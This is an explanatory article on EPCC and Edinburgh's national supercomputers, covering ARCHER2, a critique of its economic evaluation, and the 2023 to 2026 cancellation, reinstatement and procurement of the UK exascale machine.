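# EPCC, ARCHER2 and the UK exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh: plan, cancellation and reinstatement

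## EPCC and the national supercomputers in Edinburgh up to ARCHER2

A national supercomputer is a very large computer that a country buys for its researchers to share, for calculations too big for any one university's machines. Since 1994 the UK has put several in or near Edinburgh, where EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, runs them. The latest, ARCHER2, ran from 2021 until November 2026, when its owner, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), closed it. The UK government announced an £800 million successor in October 2023, dropped it in August 2024, and in June 2025 committed up to £750 million to a new plan for the same site.

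### What the machines do

Most of the work on ARCHER2 is simulation. UKRI lists weather and flood forecasting, jet engine design, new drugs and new materials among its uses. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) describes a project by three universities and Rolls-Royce on how the metal of a turbine blade solidifies during manufacture. Defects that form at that stage weaken the blade. One simulation divided a cube of metal 40 millimetres on a side into 8 billion cells, so each was a fiftieth of a millimetre across.

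A program of this kind advances in short time steps, recalculating each cell at every step from its own state and the state of its neighbours. No single processor has the speed or memory for 8 billion cells, so the program divides the cube into blocks and gives each one to a different node, one of the many separate computers inside the machine. With 1,000 nodes, each holds a block 200 cells on a side, or 8 million cells. Roughly 240,000 of these lie on the block's six faces, next to cells held by other nodes. Neighbouring nodes must exchange updated values across those faces before every step, and one late message delays the neighbours and soon the whole job. Supercomputers therefore need a very fast network between nodes as well as fast processors.

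Engineers measure a computer's speed in flops, the number of arithmetic operations it can do each second. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, an exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and an exascale machine reaches at least one exaflop. These speeds normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits. Most scientific simulations need that precision because each step builds on the previous one and rounding errors accumulate. AI training can use shorter numbers, which the same chip can often process many times faster, so a speed in flops means little without the precision.

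Another choice is the type of processor. A CPU is a general-purpose processor that handles varied and branching work well. A GPU does many simple calculations at once and dominates AI. GPUs can run simulations too, but many existing programs need substantial rewriting first. Herr reports that some of the largest cannot move to GPUs at all, because GPUs have too little memory or data passes between the nodes too slowly. The age of the software adds to the work, because most programs on ARCHER2 were in Fortran, a language from the 1950s, according to EPCC (2025).

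### EPCC and its data centre

Edinburgh physicists took up parallel computing in the 1980s on the Distributed Array Processor, a British machine that linked 4,096 very simple processors in a grid, and published 186 papers from it in six years. The university built on this work in September 1990 by opening the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre (EPCC), with money from the Department of Trade and Industry and a brief to spread parallel computing through industry as well as universities. After the money ran out, according to EPCC, two groups of staff left to found companies, one in data mining and one in traffic simulation. A large European project and a contract to run a national machine, the Cray T3D, saved the rest of the centre.

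Cray launched the T3D in 1993, and it ran as the national service from July 1994, according to *cm 200 connection machine*, a history of an older Edinburgh computer. The centre's hundredth newsletter, EPCC (2026), mistakenly places the T3D in the early 2000s. *The billion byte brain*, a Times Higher Education article from the period, describes the machine as mainly for groups of institutions working on "grand challenges" with research council support.

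EPCC next led the consortium behind HPCx, a national machine that ran from 2002 to 2010 but was housed at Daresbury in Cheshire. The national service returned to Edinburgh in 2007 with HECToR, which eventually reached about 0.8 petaflops. Its successor, ARCHER, had 118,080 cores (the parts of a processor that carry out instructions) and a peak of 2.55 petaflops, according to The Next Platform.

HECToR, ARCHER and ARCHER2 were all housed in the Advanced Computing Facility (ACF), EPCC's data centre on a country estate outside the city. The building, which is older than EPCC, opened in October 1976 as the Edinburgh Regional Computing Centre. It cost more than £2 million and served the universities of Edinburgh, Glasgow and Strathclyde, as well as government and industry. In 1987 it became a regional office for the brewer Guinness, and ten years later a virtual reality centre took over the old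 machine room for motion capture. EPCC refitted the building in 2004, and it reopened as the ACF in July 2005. EPCC records building work for almost every machine since: a cooling plant for HECToR in 2008, a third computer room for ARCHER in 2011, and alterations for ARCHER2 in 2019 and 2020.

The expansion that mattered most for later events came in December 2020, when the site gained Computer Room 4, a new substation and a 30 MVA power supply. The room was part of the Edinburgh and South East Scotland City Region Deal, a £1.3 billion programme that the UK and Scottish governments fund with local partners, and its first purpose was to house a regional data service. A supply of 30 MVA (megavolt-amperes) delivers at most 30 megawatts. Computer Room 4 had a capacity of only 6 megawatts, so the site had far more power available than the new room could use.

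UKRI owns the national supercomputer, and the Scottish Government's part in the city deal gives it no say over the machine. Two of UKRI's research councils pay the running costs. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers about four-fifths, and the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) covers the rest. The UK business ministry of the day funded the purchase. UKRI contracts EPCC to run the service and help scientists with their programs. The university provides the building, and the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, supplied the hardware. The Scottish Government's *CASE STUDY* of EPCC likewise attributes the 2025 money for the next machine to the UK Government.

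### ARCHER2

ARCHER2 arrived in two stages. The first, with 1,024 nodes, opened to early users in October 2020, so UKRI could switch off the old ARCHER in January 2021 while researchers still had a machine to use. The full system opened on 22 November 2021. It had 5,860 nodes with two 64-core CPUs in each, or 750,080 cores. Most nodes had 256 gigabytes of memory, and about a tenth had twice that. The network joined nodes into groups of 128 by electrical cable and linked every group to every other by optical fibre, so a message between any two nodes needed only a few hops. Only four nodes had GPUs, 16 in total, for developers to test their code.

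Sources give ARCHER2's speed as either 28 petaflops or about 20. The higher figure is a theoretical peak, which assumes that every core does as much arithmetic as its circuits allow on every clock cycle. In ARCHER2's hardware documentation, the peak for one node is 4.6 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), based on 128 cores that each perform 16 operations per cycle at 2.25 billion cycles a second. For all 5,860 nodes, that comes to 27 petaflops, slightly below the official 28, which the service labels an estimate.

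The lower figure comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers based on their measured speed on a standard program that solves an enormous set of linear equations. TOP500 (2021) put ARCHER2 at 19.54 petaflops, 22nd in the world. The test ran on 716,800 cores, equivalent to 5,600 of the nodes, and reached 76% of their theoretical peak of 25.80 petaflops. Research programs usually reach a smaller share of the peak because they spend more time waiting for data. For scientists, the speedup of real programs over ARCHER is a better guide. On five heavily used packages, ARCHER2 averaged more than eleven times ARCHER's output, ranging from 8.7 times for CP2K, which simulates materials atom by atom, to 18 times for a climate model.

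About 5,750 accounts ran jobs on ARCHER2 between 2021 and 2025. Materials science took 42% of the computing time, fluid dynamics 17% and climate science 10%. Industrial and commercial users held 151 of the accounts. Scotland had 15% of users, and London had twice as many. Half of all jobs needed just one node, though medium-sized jobs used most of the computing time. A heart research group at Imperial College London, for instance, ran 500 simulations for one study, each on 512 cores for five hours. All 500 could have run at once on about a third of the machine. Very large jobs became harder to schedule as the service filled up, and EPCC set aside occasional "Capability Days" for work on 512 nodes or more.

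By November 2024 ARCHER2 had fallen to 62nd in the world. In the user survey for Herr's report, 91% of respondents agreed that it met their current scientific needs, but only 60% expected it to do so in three to five years.

### The London Economics evaluation

EPSRC, ARCHER2's main funder, commissioned the consultancy London Economics in October 2024 to assess the UK's return on its spending on the machine. The report is dated November 2025 and came out in March 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* gives its main finding as more than £4.2 billion of benefits, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding, with £3.7 billion coming from academic research. The university describes the cost as £100 million to build the machine and £400 million of research funding, but the £100 million also covers running costs. The hardware alone cost £36 million.

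Any such ratio depends on what would have happened without ARCHER2, and Herr used two alternatives. The £8.30 assumes that EPSRC and NERC researchers would have had no national supercomputer, which the report calls "not realistic in practice". The other alternative assumes that UKRI would have kept the old ARCHER running, which might not have been possible either, given the machine's age and the difficulty of finding parts.

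| 2025 prices | ARCHER2 against no national machine | Old ARCHER kept on, against no national machine | ARCHER2 against old ARCHER kept on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | £4,266m | £1,464m | £2,802m |
| Part from research spillovers | £3,720m | £1,243m | £2,476m |
| Public cost, including grants | £512m | £217m | £294m |
| Benefit per £1 | £8.30 | £6.70 | £9.50 |
| Benefit per £1 without spillovers or grants | £5.20 | £3.60 | £7.30 |

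The less extreme comparison cuts the total benefit by a third but raises the return per pound, because the cost falls by more.

Research spillovers, the gains to the wider economy from academic work, make up 87% of the benefits. Herr estimated them by multiplying the grants that researchers held by a general rate of return on public research, rather than by tracing the effects of particular discoveries on ARCHER2. The rate, from a 2024 study by another consultancy, Frontier Economics, is 40p a year for each £1 of research spending. Herr assumed that these returns start after six years and last for twenty, and discounted future money at the Treasury's 3.5% a year. Twenty years of 40p are then worth about £5.70 when the returns begin, or £4.60 when discounted back a further six years. Herr applied the multiplier only to research that could not have gone ahead without ARCHER2, which it put at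 65%, the median answer in the user survey.

These inputs do not produce the published result. The £412 million of public grants in the cost figure already reflects the 65%, and 4.6 times £412 million is £1.9 billion, about half of £3.7 billion. Grants from charities and companies, which the cost figure leaves out, are too small to explain the difference. With spillovers of roughly £2 billion, the return would be about £5 per £1 instead of £8.30.

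A more basic objection is that without ARCHER2, the grants for research that depended on it would probably have gone to other research, as Herr accepts in a footnote. If that research had also returned 40% a year, the country would have had the same spillovers anyway, so they would not be evidence of the supercomputer's value. Justifying ARCHER2 would then require evidence that research on it has a higher return than the average grant, and a multiplier based on public research in general cannot provide that.

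The report's narrower calculation avoids this difficulty by leaving out the spillovers and the grants. It compares £517 million of other benefits with the £99.6 million cost of the machine, a return of £5.20 per £1. Two items make up two-thirds of the £517 million. The first, £189 million, is what researchers would otherwise have paid for commercial cloud computing, at an average list price of 6.5p per core per hour. The second, £154 million, is the extra pay and tax from people who trained on ARCHER2 and went into UK industry, assuming that their skills raise their salaries by 18.8%. Herr got that percentage by taking the average guess of 70 survey respondents, 26.8%, and cutting it by 30% to allow for optimism.

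To test the headline ratio, Herr ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Nine in ten gave a return between £4.60 and £24.10, with a median of £12.90, so the report calls £8.30 conservative. But the range for the spillover multiplier was lopsided, since it could not fall below 1.4 but could rise towards 30. The upper figure comes from a study of seven academic supercomputing projects that, as Herr notes, included only successes. All 10,000 runs also credit ARCHER2 with the full spillovers from the research that depended on it, which assumes those grants would have produced none without it.

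## The exascale plan and its cancellation, 2019 to May 2025

Planning for a UK exascale machine began before ARCHER2 arrived. A working group formed in March 2019 and had drafted a business case by August, according to *National Supercomputing* (2025), a talk by EPCC's director, Mark Parsons. A business case sets out a project's costs and benefits for the Treasury to approve. Five years later the government had still not approved one, so new ministers could drop the project without breaking a contract.

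### From a working group to a Budget promise

The UK was planning alone because it had decided to stay out of EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme that European countries set up in 2017. John Womersley, a former head of the research council that runs the UK's large scientific facilities, told Times Higher Education in 2024 that the reasoning was that a British machine might be less advanced than a European one, but British researchers would have all of it. They could still apply for time on some of the European computers, including a 375-petaflop machine in Finland that cost €145 million.

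In a report on large-scale computing (UK government, 2021), the Government Office for Science called for a Whitehall team to take charge of policy on the subject. Ministers announced a further review in June 2022, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. The four other panel members included the University of Edinburgh's dean of innovation. Their report, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), found that the UK had 1.3% of the world's large-scale computing capacity and no machine in the top 25. The panel thought the cost and risk too great for private investors alone. It recommended spending immediately on computers for AI research and on an exascale machine in two phases, with at least 250 petaflops first and a full exaflop by 2026.

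The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, took up both recommendations in the March 2023 Budget. He promised "in the region of £900 million" for an exascale supercomputer and a new AI Research Resource (AIRR), a separate pool of public computers for AI. The money was "subject to the usual business case processes". That month, Coveney and Roger Highfield pointed out in their article *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* that the Budget left it unclear whether AI would get its own machines or a share of the exascale one.

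The same week, an MP asked which department's budget the £900 million would come from. The science minister, George Freeman, did not name a department but promised details once the business case was settled, according to *ICT* (2023), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

### The planned machine

In October 2023, UKRI named Edinburgh as the preferred location for the first phase of the project. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* describes a "robust ranking exercise" between possible sites. The project still needed approval of its full business case.

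On 13 October, UKRI (2023) published a notice to start discussions with manufacturers, through a questionnaire and meetings that autumn, before it wrote a tender. Data Center Dynamics reported that the notice valued the hardware at about £348 million over two phases, the first a 250-petaflop system that UKRI wanted by December 2025. The notice gave provisional contract dates of December 2024 to November 2027.

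*The UK Exascale Project Summary* (Parsons, 2023) had described the intended design a month earlier. The machine would have about 6,000 nodes, roughly as many as ARCHER2, but each would contain four GPUs and do 50 times as much work as an ARCHER2 node. Because the number of nodes would be similar, simulations that already ran across thousands of nodes could keep dividing their work in the same way, and programmers could concentrate on rewriting the code that ran within each node. ARCHER2 would run alongside the new machine until 2026 for programs that were not ready to move.

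The 24,000 GPUs were to reach one exaflop on the equation-solving test that TOP500 uses. Parsons allowed 25 megawatts for the computer and 5 megawatts for cooling and other support, which would have used all of the new power supply at the Advanced Computing Facility. The government also required the machine to handle both simulation and AI, with a fifth of it reserved for industrial projects.

Several sums of money circulated during the project, and politicians sometimes confused them.

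| Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About £900m | March 2023 | Exascale machine and AIRR together |
| £348m | October 2023 | Hardware for both phases of the exascale machine |
| £300m | November 2023 | First AIRR computers, in Bristol and Cambridge |
| £1.3bn | August 2024 | £800m for the exascale machine plus £500m to expand AIRR |

Subtracting Edinburgh's £800 million from the original £900 million leaves £100 million for AIRR. Ministers had raised AIRR's share to £300 million by November 2023, apparently with new money, since a written answer on Parallel Parliament mentions "additional investment" in AIRR. The promise of £500 million came after that. The hardware accounted for less than half of Edinburgh's £800 million, and a machine of this size is expensive to run. At 25 megawatts, it would use about 219 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost £44 million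 at an illustrative price of 20p per kilowatt-hour.

### The decision of August 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, soon announced that she had found a £22 billion gap in the public finances. On 2 August the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* first reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would not go ahead with the exascale machine or the £500 million for AIRR. DSIT blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" from the previous government. The cut did not affect the £300 million for Bristol and Cambridge.

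The BBC also reported that the university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, which became the best-known detail of the affair. The building probably predates the government's promise of the machine, although the detail suggests that Edinburgh built it in reliance on that promise, which ministers then broke. Data-Driven Innovation's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* describes the £31 million wing as part of the City Region Deal, as Computer Room 4 was. If the wing and Computer Room 4 are the same building, it was complete in December 2020, more than two years before the Budget promise. The room's 6 megawatts of capacity would have been about enough for a first phase a quarter the size of the full machine, but far too little for the rest. According to Parsons, an application for a grant for the room went in as UKRI chose the site.

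Ministers and officials soon began to avoid calling the project cancelled. The Scottish Secretary, Ian Murray, told the Commons on 4 September that it was on hold until the October Budget and the following year's spending review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). That month UKRI added a line to its website saying the project was "paused, not cancelled". But no procurement was under way, and no restart date had been set.

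### Whether the money existed

The science secretary, Peter Kyle, denied that he had cut anything. He argued in a Commons debate on 2 September that he could not cut something that had never existed (Parallel Parliament, *Technology in Public Services*, 2024). On 5 November, he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper" with DSIT's name at the top that confirmed any of the funding (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He described the £1.3 billion as unfunded and uncosted, and said his three choices had been to take the money from the rest of his budget, to keep talking about the project without admitting that there was no money, or to look for new money that "simply was not there".

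Andrew Griffith, science minister until the election and now Kyle's opposite number, answered yes when Kyle asked him in the September debate whether the project had been fully funded. He argued that UKRI received nearly £9 billion a year and could cover the cost. Kyle's predecessor had also told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority. Pressed further, Griffith talked about "declarations of intent" and conceded that the spending review had not fully happened. According to The Herald, he had already told the Financial Times that the plan had always been to account for the investment in the 2024 autumn Budget.

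These positions are closer than they sound, because the two men meant different things by "funded". Before an agency can sign a contract for a large public project, ministers normally announce the project and tell the agency to treat it as a priority. Separately, the department needs a budget with money for the project in particular years, and the Treasury has to approve the business case.

The March 2023 Budget document announced the exascale machine in writing, along with the condition about business cases, although Kyle told the Lords that prime ministers and chancellors had announced such programmes "verbally".

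There is good evidence that the project was also a priority. UKRI had appointed a project director, compared sites and consulted manufacturers. Griffith's letter is further evidence, since he described it as setting out for UKRI what the minister wanted built. He did not claim that it allocated money, so the letter could be real and Kyle could still be right that no paper confirmed the funding.

In March 2024, Griffith was asked how much of the £900 million the government had allocated to the exascale machine. His answer, on Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024), gave the £300 million for AIRR and no figure for Edinburgh. He later said that UKRI's budget already covered the machine. UKRI's own position is even harder to reconcile with that account, because its statement on large computers, which predates the September 2024 update, said that projects would go ahead only "once funding has been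 identified".

This was largely a matter of timing. Departments had budgets only up to March 2025, and UKRI did not expect a contract before December 2024, so nearly all the spending would have fallen after those budgets ended. That is common with long projects, and governments do commit money for future years. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) records £21.7 billion of DSIT commitments under long-term contracts that the department could not cancel, but the exascale project never reached the contract stage.

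The Treasury had not approved the project either. According to Parallel Parliament, Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, said in April 2024 that market consultation was still under way, and his Labour successor, Feryal Clark, wrote on 25 July that the project remained subject to business case approval. Griffith was therefore wrong to tell the Commons that "equipment was being procured", and there were no supply contracts of the kind he urged Kyle to save. A DSIT (2025) list of major projects supports this, though more weakly, since a project could have joined the list after approval. Its six entries for March 2024 include a Met Office supercomputer with a lifetime cost of £1.24 billion and a budget for that year, but no exascale machine.

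Griffith had a better argument about affordability. UKRI spent £10.02 billion in 2024–25, so £800 million over five years would have taken about 1.6% of its budget each year. UKRI could have paid for the machine by spending less on other research. Griffith also said that officials had expected DSIT to underspend, and the National Audit Office found that it did, by £735.5 million. But that underspend was for a single year, mostly under the new government, and a department cannot normally keep such money to pay for a machine that arrives later.

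Kyle was right that no budget contained the money. His claim that the project was uncosted was weaker, since UKRI had priced the hardware and his own list of choices included paying for the machine by cutting something else. Womersley, who by then was advising the university, gave a fair description of the project's status in the summer of 2024 when he told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but had thought it would probably happen.

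### "Little strategic sense"

An unnamed senior figure in government gave the Financial Times a different explanation. According to The Herald's account, this person thought the Edinburgh machine made "little strategic sense" because it concentrated on traditional work such as scientific simulation instead of AI. They expected the autumn Budget to match the previous government's spending on supercomputing, though perhaps somewhere else.

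It is hard to know how much this view influenced the decision. Kyle told the Lords that he had not cut the project because he disliked it, and an anonymous remark may reflect one adviser's opinion. The remark was at best half right about the plan. The machine's main purpose was to take over ARCHER2's simulations, but the government had also required it to support AI, and its 24,000 GPUs could have done a lot of AI work. The remark also doesn't explain why ministers withdrew £500 million from AIRR, which was entirely for AI, on the same day, whereas a shortage of money explains both cuts.

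Womersley regretted the decision and compared it to the cancellation of part of the HS2 railway, but he also argued that the UK should not put too much into "peak computing". For every problem that needs an exascale computer, he said, ten need a tenth of its power and a hundred need a hundredth. If those ratios are roughly right, each size of problem needs about the same amount of computing in total, and a country that spent most of its computing budget on the largest machine would neglect most of its researchers.

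A large machine can run many small jobs at once, as ARCHER2 did every day, while a collection of small machines cannot run one very large job. This makes the large machine more flexible, but not cheaper. Small jobs do not need its fast network, and they compete for time with jobs that do. UKRI was already preparing separate cases for a large national service and for new mid-sized machines, so the main choice was how to divide the money between them.

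### Lobbying and delay

The university began lobbying at once. Its principal, Peter Mathieson, asked for an urgent meeting with Kyle and took the case to ministers in person. He told staff in an email that the university would "lobby strongly for the investment to be reinstated", Data Center Dynamics reported. The trade body techUK, whose technology director had sat on the Future of Compute panel, called for new proposals quickly.

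The October Budget raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms. A week later, the Lords committee asked Kyle whether he had a plan to replace the £1.3 billion of projects. He said he was still working out what computing the country needed, and promised that his eventual plan would be "fully costed, fully funded". An AI action plan that he had commissioned from the investor Matt Clifford came out in January 2025, but the government had still made no decision on Edinburgh.

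The argument had hardly changed by spring. On 14 May the Conservative spokesman, Alan Mak, told the Commons that the project had been "fully funded" and asked Kyle to reinstate it. Kyle replied that his department had received "not a single letter" about the money from the Treasury, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). Mak repeated his claim, and Kyle promised a strategy.

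The delay was changing the machine that Edinburgh would need. In his talk on 29 May, Parsons estimated that the next generation of GPUs could reach an exaflop with only 8,000 to 12,000 chips, where the 2024 design had needed 24,000. Fewer chips also means less memory and so smaller simulations, so he wanted the UK to aim for at least two exaflops instead. The government had extended ARCHER2's life only to November 2026, and with the project stalled, he saw a high risk that the UK would then have no national supercomputer.

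## The reinstated machine and the closure of ARCHER2, June 2025 to December 2026

On 11 June 2025, ten months after DSIT dropped the exascale project, Rachel Reeves committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. She did so in her Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The old project had never been funded in a Spending Review. In *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh*, Parsons described a year of lobbying and talks with DSIT that involved companies and public laboratories as well as academics.

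A month later, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) named EPCC the first National Supercomputing Centre. DSIT wants a network of these centres to run the most powerful public machines, look after datasets, develop software and train people. Parsons said in EPCC's newsletter (EPCC, 2025) that the new status was in many ways more important than the machine, because it would shape the centre for a decade. The status has already changed how the UK buys a supercomputer. EPCC had no part in choosing the earlier national machines it ran, but Parsons chairs the group choosing the new one.

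### How much of the old project came back

| | 2023 plan | 2025 project |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £800m | Up to £750m |
| Hardware | About £348m, in two phases | £300m to £330m including VAT |
| Buyer | UKRI | UKRI, which will own the machine |
| Site | Advanced Computing Facility | Advanced Computing Facility |
| Processors | About 24,000 GPUs | GPUs, in a number that depends on the supplier |
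| Speed | One exaflop | At least one exaflop, according to EPCC |
| Power for the computer | 25 MW | 24 MW |
| First service | December 2025 | 2027, later early 2028 |
| Overlap with ARCHER2 | Until 2026 | None |

The reinstated project is physically much the same as the original, though two years later and with newer chips. It is formally a new project, because the Treasury never approved the 2023 business case and UKRI had to write another. In October 2025 the new case was still waiting for approval from DSIT and the Treasury, but this time the government had already set money aside in the Spending Review.

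National announcements have avoided the word "exascale". The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* promised "the UK's most powerful supercomputer" without using the word, and left DSIT and UKRI to decide the machine's size based on value for money and users' needs. The roadmap's target was a place among "the top 5 supercomputers of today", which did not then require an exaflop. A case study on a Scottish Government website, however, promised the UK's first "exascale capability" from mid-2027.

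In June 2026, EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gave the new machine's speed as at least one exaflop, without using the term. EPCC compared this with ARCHER2's 20 petaflops, which is a 64-bit measurement, so it presumably did not mean an AI exaflop, which is much easier to reach. Two weeks earlier, UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, had been more cautious. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that the machine would be in the world's top 50, but that he could not give its ranking until UKRI had bought the hardware.

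His caution makes sense, because UKRI has a fixed budget and the machine's speed will depend on what suppliers charge. The hardware budget is at most £275 million excluding VAT. Parsons thought an exaflop would need 8,000 to 12,000 GPUs, which works out at £23,000 to £34,000 per GPU, and that amount also has to cover the network, the storage and the rest of each node.

### What the £750 million pays for

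The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes the £750 million as the cost of building the service and running it for five years, with an allowance for overruns. According to Parsons, many manufacturers at first thought it was all for the computer. In a notice to suppliers in October 2025, UKRI (2025) put the computer's cost at £300 million to £330 million including VAT, which leaves £420 million to £450 million for electricity, building work, staff and contingency.

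Electricity could account for about half of the remainder. At full load, 24 megawatts comes to about 210 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, the illustrative price also used for the 2023 design, that would cost £42 million a year, or £210 million over five years. If the other 6 megawatts planned for the room were also in constant use, the five-year bill would rise to about £263 million. Real consumption should be lower, since no machine runs at full load every hour. Each one-penny change in the unit price would add or remove around £10 million over the five years.

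### A purchase outside the Procurement Act

In its October notice, UKRI set out an ordinary public purchase. It would meet manufacturers at a supercomputing conference in St Louis in November, publish a tender in February 2026 and start a five-year contract that September, with an option to extend it to 2033.

The tender did not appear in February. On 30 July 2026 UKRI amended the notice to say it had decided the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act 2023, the main law on public purchasing (Cabinet Office, 2026). UKRI cited "recent government guidance concerning national security considerations" but did not describe the risk. It said it would take no further steps under the Act and told readers to disregard the rest of the notice.

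EPCC (2026) reported in its autumn newsletter that a procurement had begun at the end of July and that it expected a winner in early 2027. UKRI is therefore still buying the machine despite the amendment, through a process outside the Act.

The Act would normally have required UKRI to publish the tender, the award and the contract for a purchase of this size, but UKRI no longer has to. It can still name the winner, and EPCC hopes to do so in its next newsletter, but the price, the number of bidders and the performance the supplier has guaranteed may stay private. The last public estimate, £300 million to £330 million, was in the part of the notice that UKRI withdrew. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how much speed the country got for its money, although the National Audit Office can still examine the spending on Parliament's behalf.

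### The building and the timetable

EPCC describes the planned computer as a large GPU system similar to those EuroHPC has installed around Europe. Parsons sees one advantage in the delay, because programmers have meanwhile adapted many widely used research programs to such machines. He expects several of the most important programs to be ready on the first day, while users of more specialised ones are still converting theirs.

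The computer will go into Computer Room 4, where builders are increasing the power capacity from 6 megawatts to 30. EPCC compares the 24 megawatts for the machine, supplied to a space the size of a sports hall, to the average consumption of 14 Edinburgh Airports. Cooling and electrical equipment will fill about 70% of the building. The design relies on Scotland's cool air for much of the cooling, and EPCC plans to warm university buildings with the waste heat. Researchers will also study whether the waste heat could help heat local homes by warming water in disused mines.

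Robertson Construction started work in June 2026. By 22 September the steel frame was complete, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, visited to sign the final beam. EPCC expects the building to be finished in autumn 2027.

The forecast opening date has moved back several times:

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected start |
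|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UKRI | December 2025, for the first phase of the old plan |
| July 2025 | DSIT | 2027 |
| November 2025 | EPCC | Mid-2027 |
| March 2026 | National Audit Office | December 2027 |
| June 2026 | UKRI | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | EPCC | Early 2028 |

The late tender caused only part of the delay beyond mid-2027. Even if UKRI had signed a contract in September 2026 as planned, the enlarged room would not have been ready for the computer until autumn 2027.

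Early 2028 is also a tight target. It leaves roughly three to six months after the building is finished to install and test thousands of processors. ARCHER2 was 18 months late, according to the National Audit Office, because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected. Parsons hopes that EPCC's role in the purchase will shorten the time between installation and service, but the new machine will also use processors that are new to the market.

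### The end of ARCHER2

Researchers had more than a year's warning that ARCHER2 would close. NERC (2025) told them in September 2025 that it could not guarantee supercomputer time after November 2026, and advised them to look at other public machines or commercial services. It did not expect any new applications for ARCHER2.

ARCHER2's shutdown guide set the end of access for 17:00 on Friday 20 November 2026. EPCC's autumn newsletter, published before that date, listed the machine as decommissioned in November. Users could submit jobs until access ended but would lose the results of any still running at that point, because the main file systems closed then too. A separate archive will keep its data until the end of March 2027. EPCC also offered some longer-term storage but warned that this could not hold everything on ARCHER2.

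The new service is due in the first quarter of 2028, so the UK will be without a national supercomputer for between 13 and 16 months. When ARCHER2 replaced its predecessor in 2020 and 2021, researchers could use the first part of the new machine before UKRI switched off the old one. Parsons wrote in the autumn newsletter that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement would arrive.

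Chapman defended UKRI's record to the Public Accounts Committee in June. He said it had seen the need in good time and written a business case, but that there "was not enough fiscal headroom" to go ahead. He said UKRI had since paid for smaller machines to use in the interim, and that from November these would provide more computing capacity than ARCHER2 did, so "there should be no gap for the users". His answer explains why the new machine is late, but not why ARCHER2 had to close first. UKRI could argue that its money was better spent on newer processors that could be used for several years than on running an ageing machine for one more. The National Audit Office nevertheless concluded that both DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ARCHER2.

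### What the smaller machines can replace

Chapman meant the National Compute Resources (NCRs), six machines at Birmingham, Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, University College London and the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* announced £76 million for four of them. The Edinburgh machine, Cirrus, received £19.5 million of new investment, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*.

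Cirrus is the largest NCR and the closest substitute for ARCHER2, since it also uses CPUs and a fast network. The money would expand it from 256 nodes to 640, with 184,320 cores (EPCC, 2026). That is about a quarter of ARCHER2's 750,080. Each of the newer cores should do more work, but would need to be about four times as fast to make up the difference.

Most ARCHER2 jobs would fit easily on Cirrus, since half of them used a single node. A job of 512 ARCHER2 nodes, the minimum for a Capability Day, would take up a little over a third of Cirrus if it used the same number of cores. The 500 simulations of the Imperial College heart study would together need more cores than Cirrus has, so they would have to run in batches. A single simulation on more than about 1,440 ARCHER2 nodes would not fit without changes. The other NCRs cannot supply the missing cores, because a tightly linked simulation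 cannot run across machines in different cities.

Chapman's claim about total capacity may still be correct, since six computers together can do more arithmetic than one. But some of that capacity already had users, including Cirrus's original 256 nodes and two NCRs that existed before the programme. GPUs are also little use to researchers whose programs run only on CPUs.

Access is a more immediate problem. UKRI arranged to move some existing ARCHER2 projects to the NCRs, and the National Audit Office reported that UKRI would give priority to researchers who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. For everyone else, ARCHER2's list of alternatives showed only Cirrus open to academic applicants. Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London had no access available, Bristol had no general access, and the Hartree Centre was open only to industry. UKRI had not yet published a common way to apply.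 Through EuroHPC, which the UK has joined, researchers can also seek time on European machines, including Germany's very large JUPITER, but they have to compete with applicants from across Europe.

Users of large CPU programs will still have the problem after 2028, because the new machine will run on GPUs. EPCC plans to keep Cirrus beside it for programs that need CPUs, with support until at least 2031. Unless UKRI buys a larger CPU machine, the largest among the NCRs will have a quarter of the cores that researchers had until November.

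### The promise of regular renewal

In 2023, before the cancellation, Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield criticised the UK's lack of a long-term vision for supercomputing. Parsons says the problem arises because a national supercomputer lasts about five years and governments have funded each one as a separate investment, so every replacement has needed a new decision and has tended to arrive late.

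DSIT accepted much of this criticism in its 2025 roadmap. It warned that most of the UK's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It promised a multi-year funding model with "regular refresh cycles" to prevent "cliff-edges in the future". Parsons wrote of a planned ten-year rolling strategy.

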